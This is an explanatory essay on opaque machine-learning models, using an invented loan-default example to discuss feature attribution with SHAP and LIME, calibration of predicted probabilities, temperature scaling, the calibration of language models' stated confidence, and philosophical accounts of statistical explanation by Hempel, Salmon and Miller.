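# Explaining the predictions of opaque models: predicted probabilities and feature attribution

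## What does an opaque model tell its user, and what does it leave out?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, fitted by a computer to past cases, that turns the description of a new case into a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return 0.80 as the probability that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay the loan. Many models return only the number, and the calculation behind it has so many steps that nobody can follow or summarise it, even with the complete program. Such models are called opaque. Feature-attribution methods try to supply some of the missing explanation by giving each input a number for its share in a single prediction. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these methods, SHAP and LIME, as the most widely used tools for explaining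 a finished model in empirical research.

The inputs are called features. For a loan, a feature might be the applicant's debt; for an image, it is a pixel, and for a text, a word. Training, which fits the model to data, usually takes the form of supervised learning, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes as a search. Developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know. They choose a class of candidate functions, such as all neural networks of a certain shape, and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction falls from the true outcome. An algorithm then adjusts the function's numerical weights step by step to reduce the average loss on the past cases. Finally, the developers test the result on cases they had held back, and if it does well, they usually put it to use.

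This procedure doesn't test whether people can read the function, so an unreadable function can pass as easily as a short, simple one. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described this approach as a separate culture of statistics. The older culture assumes that a random process of a given form produced the data, while the newer one uses algorithmic models and treats that process as unknown.

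### A scorecard and a forest

Lenders do have readable models. A credit scorecard lists some features, assigns points to each possible answer, and converts the total into a risk. According to Open Risk Manual's *Logistic Regression Credit Scorecard*, one type of scorecard is widely used in consumer and small-business lending. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives an example built from the records of 150,000 borrowers to predict serious delinquency within two years. It uses five features and whole-number points. The risk is 2.8% for a total of 9 or less, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 48.9% for 20, and 90.0% for 25 or more. A lender could send everyone with 10 points or more to further review. In a passage on finance quoted in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), Finlay says the format is attractive because it is easy to explain and working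 out a score takes only addition.

Even a larger scorecard fits on a page or two. The one in *Scorecard Model Report*, a piece of software documentation, has 57 rows for 13 features. On this scorecard, more points mean less risk. An applicant whose checking account is below zero gets 22.06 points for that feature, while an applicant with no checking account gets 62.86. A credit history labelled "all paid" gets 18.72 points and one labelled "critical/other existing credit" gets 55.78, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Somebody at the bank ought to ask about those two rows, and can do so because the scorecard shows them.

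A decision tree is a chain of questions (is the debt above 10,000? did the applicant miss a payment last year?) that ends in a prediction, and a person can trace a small one by hand. A random forest grows several hundred trees, each on a different random sample of the data, and averages their results. A developer can print every tree accurately and in full, but the printout yields no rule of the form "refuse people who ...", because each prediction combines hundreds of different paths. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) borrows the philosopher Zerilli's vocabulary to describe this situation, in which a person can in principle decipher every element of the forest but its "overall decision logic" remains unfathomable.

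Neural networks are worse in this respect. A network passes its inputs through many layers, each of which multiplies them by learned weights and applies a nonlinear transformation. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. All the weights can be inspected, and Duede grants that the network is fully transparent in this purely mathematical sense. But a weight deep inside the network doesn't belong to a named feature, so a reader can't tell from the weights what role debt plays, as they could with a simple linear formula.

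Secrecy is a different problem, though the two often occur together. *How the machine thinks*, whose cases include credit scoring and loan qualification, distinguishes deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. Publishing a model would end the secrecy, and a course in statistics would address the illiteracy, but a forest would still be just as long to read. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from a broader definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for understanding it. Under this definition, a scorecard that a lender keeps secret is opaque to the applicant but not to the lender, while a large network is opaque to both, even though its developers typically have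 every weight.

Whether the training process is also opaque is less settled. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious in the training procedure, which students in a first course often have to program themselves, and holds that only the trained network is impossible to survey. Stein and Raidl hold that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how their network learned. The two positions seem compatible, since the first concerns the training procedure and the second concerns what happens to the weights when it runs. Either way, an applicant who is told how the bank trained its model still does not learn the reason for the 0.80.

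Opacity does not always matter. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, which suggested that a connection existed and where to look for it. The proof of the eventual result did not depend on the network. Duede argues that opacity becomes a difficulty when people treat the output itself as the finding or as the ground for a serious decision. This is usually the case with a loan refusal, because no proof later replaces the prediction.

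### An invented loan decision

The following invented model is small enough to check by hand. It predicts a loan applicant's probability of default from two yes/no features, high debt and a recent missed payment. The lender refuses any applicant whose predicted probability is 0.35 or above.

| High debt | Recent missed payment | Predicted probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | loan granted |
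| yes | no | 0.20 | loan granted |
| no | yes | 0.30 | loan granted |
| yes | yes | 0.80 | loan refused |

The applicant has both high debt and a recent missed payment, so the lender refuses.

These four rows are the entire model, so nothing about it is opaque. In principle, every model with a finite number of possible inputs has a table like this. But with thirty yes/no features, the table would have more than a billion rows, and real features such as income take many more than two values. We can imagine the applicant facing a model of that size with no table to consult.

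### Three questions about one number

Someone looking at the 0.80 may want to know how likely default is, why the model returned this number, or why borrowers like this default. People easily confuse these questions, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

The reason for a model's output can differ from the reason the output is true. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, lists an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background instead of the animal. This did not hurt its performance on test images, so it seemed a good guide to which animal was in the picture, even though snow has no part in making an animal a wolf.

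The model is built to estimate likelihood. Whether to trust the 0.80 depends on how the model produces its probabilities and on how often such applicants actually default. Developers can check the default rate against records without knowing how the model works inside. A lender setting aside money for losses may need little else. But a probability alone may not be enough to choose the right response. In the textbook's example, a firm predicts which customers will leave. The marketing team could send a voucher to everyone with a high probability, but if those customers are leaving because the firm sends too many emails, the voucher may be the wrong response.

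A user who asks why the model returned 0.80 is asking about a calculation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that convey how the parts of a case relate to the model's output. In its example, a model predicts flu for a patient, and the explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, where sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows of medicine and decide whether to accept the prediction. She might well reject it if the list included a medically irrelevant feature such as the patient's ID number, which correlated strongly with the diagnosis in a real case the paper mentions.

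Explaining how a model predicts default may do little to explain why borrowers default. Suppose that borrowers usually default because they lose their jobs, and that the bank does not record employment. Job loss causes the debt, the missed payment and the default. An accurate account of the model would list the debt and the missed payment, which are its only inputs, and omit the job loss. An applicant who borrowed from a relative to clear the debt would change the prediction but still be out of work.

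Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and found that about 42.5% of them read the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One paper used them to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. Wang and colleagues accept such findings only as hypotheses for other methods to test. This seems right, given what SHAP and LIME compute. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen set of comparison cases, and their results become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state and that hold even more rarely.

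The problem would remain even if the model used only true causes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that changing one feature in the world can change others. For example, an applicant who puts every spare pound into paying off one debt may miss the next payment on another.

### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation of the model's output can be local, covering a single case ("this applicant's missed payment raised the prediction"), or global, covering the model in general ("the model relies heavily on missed payments"). A typical global method shuffles one feature's values among all the cases and measures how much the model's errors grow.

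An average over all cases and a local explanation of one case can't replace each other. In the loan table, high debt moves the probability from 0.10 to 0.20 for someone with no missed payment, and from 0.30 to 0.80 for someone with one. If nine applicants in ten have no missed payment, high debt adds 0.14 on average, although it adds either 0.10 or 0.50 for any one applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues point out more generally that features that matter across the whole model may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. A developer looking for faults may well prefer the average, while a refused applicant has more use for the local explanation.

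Explanations also differ in whether they are built into the model or added after training. The scorecard's developers restricted the search to models that a person can read, which makes it an alternative to explaining an opaque model. Its points are the calculation itself, so they cannot misrepresent how it reaches a score. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which an analyst applies to a model after training. LIME is designed to ignore the model's internals, so it works on a forest, a network or a scorecard alike. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this black-boxing by choice from the opacity that complexity makes unavoidable. *Methods Overview* describes attributions from SHAP or LIME as a kind of model placed on top of the one they explain, and for that reason doubts that they suit high-stakes justification.

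There is no sharp line between readable and opaque models. A person can read each weight in a linear formula with hundreds of features but can hardly understand the formula as a whole. *Methods Overview* would apply "entirely interpretable" only to very short trees and very sparse formulas, if to anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines a model's interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. It defines explanation broadly, to include rules, similar cases and statements of what would have changed the result. Attribution is one narrow kind of explanation that divides a single prediction into a contribution from each feature.

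### What the applicant receives

Suppose first that the lender sends the applicant a letter with only the predicted probability of default, 0.80. If the lender also discloses the threshold of 0.35, the applicant learns that the prediction is far above it. In either case, the applicant can't tell from the letter which entries in the file affected the prediction.

With an attribution list, the letter contains this as well:

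debt +0.30, missed payment +0.40

Both numbers are positive, so both features raise the predicted probability of default, and the missed payment raises it more. Together they add 0.70, which takes the prediction from 0.10 for an applicant with neither problem to 0.80 for this applicant. A method such as SHAP computes these numbers by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant can see from the list that the mistake is worth disputing.

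Neither letter includes the other three rows of the table or explains why people with such records fail to repay. The list also takes the 0.80 as given. If only half of the applicants with both problems defaulted, the method would still divide 0.70 between debt and the missed payment in the same way.

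## How does a model produce a probability, and when can the number be trusted?

Most models compute a score that can take any value, then use a formula in the last step to convert it to a number between 0 and 1. The formula makes the result look like a probability. Whether 80% of the applicants who receive 0.80 default depends on how the developers trained the model and on how closely the new applicants resemble the ones in the training data.

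### From scores to probabilities

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual score is the log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A probability of 0.80 therefore means odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 and log-odds of ln 4 = 1.386. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean that repayment is more likely. The logistic function turns log-odds z back into a probability:

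p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression, the method behind many credit scorecards, computes z by adding a fixed amount for each feature to a starting value. In the invented loan model, an applicant with neither high debt nor a missed payment has a probability of 0.10, or log-odds of −2.197. High debt alone adds 0.811 to the log-odds, and a missed payment alone adds 1.350. If the model only added these amounts, an applicant with both problems would have log-odds of −0.036 and a probability of 0.49. The probability in the table is 0.80, so the model must add a further 1.42 for the combination. A developer who uses logistic regression has to specify this extra term, while forests and neural networks can learn it from the data.

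A neural network that chooses among several classes usually ends in a softmax. The network computes one score per class, and the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a score of 2 for wolf, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two classes, softmax gives the same answer as the logistic function applied to the difference between the scores. The probabilities always add up to 1, even if the photograph shows something that belongs to none of the classes.

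A random forest produces a probability without such a formula. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) describes a version that returns the share of trees voting for each class. Each tree votes for the class to which it assigns the highest probability, so 400 votes for default from 500 trees give 0.80. This share can differ from the default rate among similar borrowers. Suppose that every tree places the applicant in a group of past borrowers of whom 60% defaulted. Every tree then votes for default, and the forest returns 1.00. Other versions average the trees' percentages and would return 0.60.

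Those percentages can be unreliable too. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains, citing earlier work, that a tree's questions are chosen to leave only one outcome in each final group, which pushes its estimates towards 0 and 1, and that the groups can be so small that the estimates are unstable. If a group holds only three borrowers and all of them defaulted, the tree gives a default probability of 1.00. One remedy, the Laplace correction, adds one imaginary borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, which lowers the estimate to 4/5 = 0.80, but it can reduce the accuracy of the forest as a whole. The 2017 paper on default models cites two studies that found forests' probabilities satisfactory and two that saw room for improvement.

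### What log loss rewards

Developers commonly use log loss to train models that output probabilities. For each past case, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a borrower defaulted, the loss is 0.22 for a model that gave default a probability of 0.80, and 4.61 for one that gave it 0.01.

Suppose that 80% of applicants with both problems default. Predicting 0.80 for all of them gives an average log loss of 0.500 per applicant, the lowest possible. Predicting 0.95 raises it to 0.640, because the loss is very large for the few who repay, and predicting 0.60 raises it to 0.592. A loss that counted only wrong yes-or-no answers would be the same for 0.60 and 0.95, since both amount to "will default". In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the general result that expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities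 equal the true ones.

Real training rarely gets that far, but a weaker argument may be enough. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on all those questions would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. They prove that a model's confidence matches its accuracy if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds such adjustments, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

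However, training lowers the loss on a limited number of past cases. Suppose eight of ten past applicants with both problems defaulted. A model that uses only those two features can do no better than predict 0.80 for all ten. A flexible model with thirty more features may be fit to some detail, perhaps a postcode, that happens to distinguish the two who repaid. It can then predict nearly 1 for the eight who defaulted and nearly 0 for the other two, which brings the loss on these ten close to zero. The model may then give the next applicant 0.99 because of a detail that has no value for predicting default.

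Guo and colleagues describe this process in neural networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, log loss on new images rose in the later stages while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would keep the later network, which is the better classifier.

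*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows that logistic regression, though a simple model, is overconfident even when its form is exactly right and data are plentiful. This overconfidence is of the order of the number of features divided by the number of cases. That ratio is 0.05 with 100 features and 2,000 cases. It is much smaller for a lender with a short scorecard and 150,000 past borrowers, so the effect should be small there.

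### Checking the probabilities against outcomes

A model is calibrated if, for every value p, the outcome occurs in a share p of the cases to which the model gives p. Because few cases receive exactly the same number, analysts sort the predictions into bins, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

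ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, f_b is the share of cases in the bin where the outcome occurred, and p_b is the average prediction in the bin. For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually compare the probability of the top class with how often that class is correct.

Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.90 for each of 50 events, of which 40 occur, and 0.60 for each of another 50, of which 30 occur. The gap between the observed frequency and the predicted probability is |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10 in the higher bin and zero in the lower. Each bin holds half the events, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

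The outcome occurred in 70 of these 100 cases. A second model that predicts this base rate, 0.70, for every case would have an ECE of exactly zero, but it couldn't distinguish one case from another. AUROC measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen case where the outcome occurred gets a higher prediction than one where it didn't, counting ties as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.62, and the second's is 0.50, which is chance. A lender choosing between them should prefer the first model, because its miscalibration is easier to fix than the second model's inability to rank cases.

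The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. It reflects both qualities, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.205 and the second 0.210. If the first model's 0.90 predictions became 0.80, its score would fall to 0.200.

Calibration is also a property of groups. If half the applicants who receive 0.80 are certain to default and the other half have a 60% chance of defaulting, the prediction is calibrated for the group but wrong for every applicant in it. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bin boundaries.

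Checking a model's probabilities is harder for a lender. The bank in the example refuses every applicant whose predicted probability of default is 0.35 or above, so once the rule is in force it can't observe whether 80% of the applicants given 0.80 would have defaulted. To find out, it needs records from before the rule, or it has to lend to some applicants it expects to default.

### Temperature scaling

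Developers can often repair miscalibration without retraining the model. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds score (or, for softmax, every class score) by a single number T. They choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards an even chance, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2, log-odds of 1.386 become 0.693, so a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.667. The four rows of the loan table change as follows.

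| High debt | Recent missed payment | Original probability | Probability with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the applicants or the most probable outcome for each of them, which is why the literature describes it as harmless to accuracy. But this lender's threshold is 0.35. If the lender keeps that threshold after scaling, it will refuse applicants with only a missed payment, who used to get their loans.

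A single number can't correct every kind of error. In the example with 100 cases, T = 1.585 turns the faulty 0.90 into the correct 0.80 but also moves the correct 0.60 to 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. A more flexible correction could repair both groups, but it can also overfit the held-back cases. Guo and colleagues tried several corrections on a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, while a correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised it to 25.49%.

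That 2017 paper made overconfidence a standard complaint about neural networks. Research from 2005 had found that networks were well calibrated on two-class problems, but most of the 2017 experiments gave an ECE between 4% and 10% before any correction. The paper linked the change to larger networks and weaker regularisation (fewer restraints on how closely a network fits its training data), but did not claim to have shown the cause.

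Not all networks are overconfident now. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that many newer image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found underconfidence in later ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, because it was right more often than its probabilities implied. An older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, which made the newer network better in both accuracy and calibration.

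Some methods deal with the problem during training instead. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), an ordinary 50-layer network had an ECE of 4.16% on a ten-class image task. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.14%. The same network trained with the paper's method had an ECE of 0.65% without temperature scaling.

### When the new cases differ

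All these figures come from test cases that resemble the training data. Suppose the loan model is calibrated and a recession then doubles everybody's odds of default. The correct probability for an applicant with neither problem rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and for an applicant with both it rises from 0.80 to 0.89. No temperature can correct for this, because dividing the log-odds raises one of these probabilities and lowers the other. The bank would have to add ln 2 to every applicant's log-odds. An older method, Platt scaling, includes such a constant, but the bank can fit it only after it has seen enough borrowers default or repay in the recession.

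Experiments on images show the same weakness. Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs in 19 ways, such as adding fog or blur, at five levels of severity. As the images got worse, the older networks became more overconfident. The newer ones became better calibrated, apparently because they started out underconfident and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removes that initial underconfidence. At the highest severity, it made the ECE of EVA, a newer network, 0.034 higher than with no correction.

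The newer networks also lost their advantage in some settings. When Hekler and colleagues retrained them on skin images and tested them on corrupted versions, calibration errors again rose along with classification errors. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a comparable failure for satellite images. Under moderately heavy cloud, temperature scaling did not improve one model's ECE (0.400 before, 0.403 after) because the temperature had been fitted on clear images.

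### Three probabilities in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax turns the scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities. Initial training on log loss pushes these probabilities towards how often each token follows the preceding ones in text. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", it is predicting how the text continues, so a false statement can also get a high probability if people often repeat it.

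The probability that an answer is correct differs from the probability the model gives a token. For a multiple-choice question, the two can be close, because the token "B" is the whole answer. For an open question, Nakkiran and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the answer's probability is spread over many wordings. They estimate the answer's total probability by asking the model the same question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 35 replies mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.70. The model is calibrated in this sense if, across all questions where the most common answer gets 70% of the replies, that answer is right 70% of the time.

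Finally, a user can ask how sure the model is, and it may write "80%". The model generates this figure in the same way as any other text, so nothing in the procedure makes it match the token probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and that users mostly rely on the stated confidence.

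*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the source of the mismatch inside the networks. A network's intermediate computations contained a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer would be right. The signal for its stated confidence lay in a nearly perpendicular direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first signal reduced the calibration error, which suggests that the networks often contained better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveyed.

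### How well are language models calibrated?

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using trivia questions and mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones.

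Further training to make a model a helpful assistant often worsened its calibration, typically by making it overconfident. In three versions of one Mistral model, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers, which still uses log loss, but became much worse after training on preferences between answers, which doesn't. Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration. When base models used it on school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 attempts, so agreement between attempts understated how reliable the answer was.

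Comparisons between a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence depend heavily on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. It kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

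The token scores had an average ECE of about 0.31 in both settings, compared with 0.433 for stated confidence, although they were mostly too low in the first setting and too high in the second. Which kind of confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones depended on the choice of text. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while the token scores had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. A claim that one kind of confidence is better therefore means little without the exact prompt.

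Commercial models often do not reveal their token probabilities, so most tests of them use stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some questions needed careful calculation, and others were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

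A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also improves with accuracy. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly, so the volunteer's score must owe more to the confidence percentages they gave.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to be better at predicting which questions they will get right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. But a high correlation does not establish calibration, because a model that always overstated its confidence by 20 points would have a perfect correlation.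 The paper did find overconfidence on tasks such as logical reasoning.

More reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving a problem. Calibration improved in many cases, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it became substantially worse on logic problems.

Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well AI agents answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right, whether the evidence was clean or buried. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

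This is weak evidence for ranking the two companies. On the proof problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 had an overall ECE of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. At each model's highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 was the second-best solver but had an ECE of 0.27.

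Stated confidence is also less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled several answers per question, kept the most common one, and averaged the confidence stated with it. The ECE was 17.62% on questions like those used in training and 30.53% on other kinds. Extra training aimed at calibration reduced these to 9.67% and 18.19%, which narrowed the gap.

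Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can depend on how hard the questions are. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on school mathematics, though a different prompt changed the result. Models' stated confidence tends to be far too high on Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers admitted only questions that leading models had failed or had answered worse than chance. Part of that excess comes from the selection, because the questions that models got wrong will include many that they got wrong with high confidence.

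## Does a predicted probability explain the prediction?

A calibrated probability can be a good reason for a decision. Suppose the lender in the invented example earns 35 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 65 on one that ends in default. If p is the probability of default, the expected value of lending is

35 × (1 − p) − 65 × p = 35 − 100p

The expected value is positive only when p is below 0.35, so the lender refuses applicants at or above that figure. The four rows of the loan table, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80, have expected values of 25, 15, 5 and −45. If the lender made a hundred loans to applicants like the refused one, it would earn 20 × 35 = 700 and lose 80 × 65 = 5,200, an average loss of 45 per loan.

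The threshold depends on the lender's gains and losses. A lender that lost only 35 on a default would break even at 0.50. Both lenders need the 0.80 to be calibrated, but neither needs to know how the model computed it. Miller (2018) draws this distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good but need not describe the process that led to it.

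Suppose a larger model gives a probability of 0.80 both to the refused applicant and to a newcomer who has no debts and has never missed a payment, but who opened his first bank account two months ago and has since applied to nine lenders. A loan to either has an expected value of −45, so the lender treats them alike. But paying off debt might help the refused applicant and can't help the newcomer, and they would need to check different entries in their files for mistakes. Because the probability is the same for both, neither can work out from it whether paying off debt might help or which entries to check.

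The 0.80 and the threshold together explain the refusal. But an applicant who hears this will probably ask why the prediction was 0.80.

### Causes and contrasts

Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concludes that people explain an event by its causes, usually picking one or two out of many, and by contrast. Someone who asks why P happened normally wants to know why P happened rather than Q. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil.

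The right answer to the applicant therefore depends on the foil. If she is comparing herself with a friend who got a loan despite high debt, the difference is her missed payment. If the friend had missed a payment but had little debt, the difference is her debt. If she is thinking of her own successful application last year, when she had neither problem, both matter. Her predicted probability is 0.80 in all three cases, so quoting it doesn't answer her question in any of them. People often leave the foil unstated, so whoever explains the decision may have to guess it. Some philosophers deny that every such question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people who ask out of curiosity may just want to know how the event came about.

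His claim about probabilities is more careful than its label, "Probabilities probably don't matter". He grants that truth and likelihood are important in explanation, but says that citing a probability or a statistical pattern works less well than citing a cause, and leaves people unsatisfied unless they also hear what causes the pattern.

The support for this is weaker than one might expect. Miller relies mainly on two imagined cases, which are persuasive but are not experiments. In the first, taken from Josephson and Josephson, someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Someone painted it" is a better answer than "All the balls in the bag are red." In the second, a student asks why she got 50% in an exam, and the teacher replies only that most students got about 50%.

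The related experiments Miller describes mostly concern whether people prefer the most likely explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred pregnancy, which accounts for all three, to a combination of three separate causes. Lombrozo pointed out that they might have assumed all the causes were equally common, which would make the simpler explanation more likely too. In her own experiments, participants who were told how common each disease was still tended to favour a single cause when a combination was more probable, but less strongly. The preference weakened further when she told them the probability of the combination. So people use probabilities when they choose between explanations. As Miller describes them, none of these experiments tested how people react when a probability is the whole explanation.

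Even so, the student's complaint also seems to apply to the loan letter, because "80% of applicants like you default" has the same form as "most students got about 50%".

### High probability or relevance

Miller reports that most researchers have given up statistical theories of everyday explanation. Philosophers of science had a similar debate about scientific explanation. From 1948 onwards, Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that people should have expected it, given certain facts. For example, he explains John Jones's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection by saying that Jones took penicillin and that almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. The explanation is an argument whose premises make the conclusion highly probable. A borrower's default would fit this pattern reasonably well: 80% of borrowers with high debt and a missed payment default,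 and this borrower had both, so the default was to be expected.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with cases that fit the pattern but explain nothing. In one, John Jones takes vitamin C and his cold is gone within a week, as almost all colds are after vitamin C. But almost all colds are gone within a week without it too. In another, Jones takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Similarly, in the loan example, if 80% of applicants with both problems default, then presumably so do 80% of such applicants who apply on a Tuesday, but the day explains nothing even though the probability is just as high.

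Salmon argued that a fact helps to explain an event if it changes the event's probability. Someone who asks why an A turned out to be B has chosen the As as the reference class. The answer cites a further property C that makes an A more or less likely to be B than As in general. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, 20 have only high debt, 10 have only a missed payment, 10 have both and 60 have neither. Using the probabilities in the loan table, 4 + 3 + 8 + 6 = 21 of them would default. The probability of default is 0.21 for applicants in general, 0.55 for those with a missed payment, and 0.80 for those with both problems. The missed payment and the debt are therefore relevant, but the day of the week isn't, because it doesn't change the probability.

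On this view, a fact can explain an event that remains unlikely. Salmon's example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop it, but most of them never do. The syphilis still explains the paresis, because it raises a probability that would otherwise be zero. Similarly, a borrower with only a missed payment has a default probability of 0.30 and will probably repay. If he defaults, Salmon can cite the missed payment as an explanation because it raised the probability from 0.10, but Hempel can't because he requires the probability to be high.

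In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) accepted most of the criticisms of Hempel but still held that an explanation must make the event it explains probable. He also required the probability to be objective, because people's expectations do not explain why coins land tails. This second requirement is a problem for anyone who offers the model's output as an explanation of default. An output of 0.80 is an estimate, and borrowers don't default because of the estimate.

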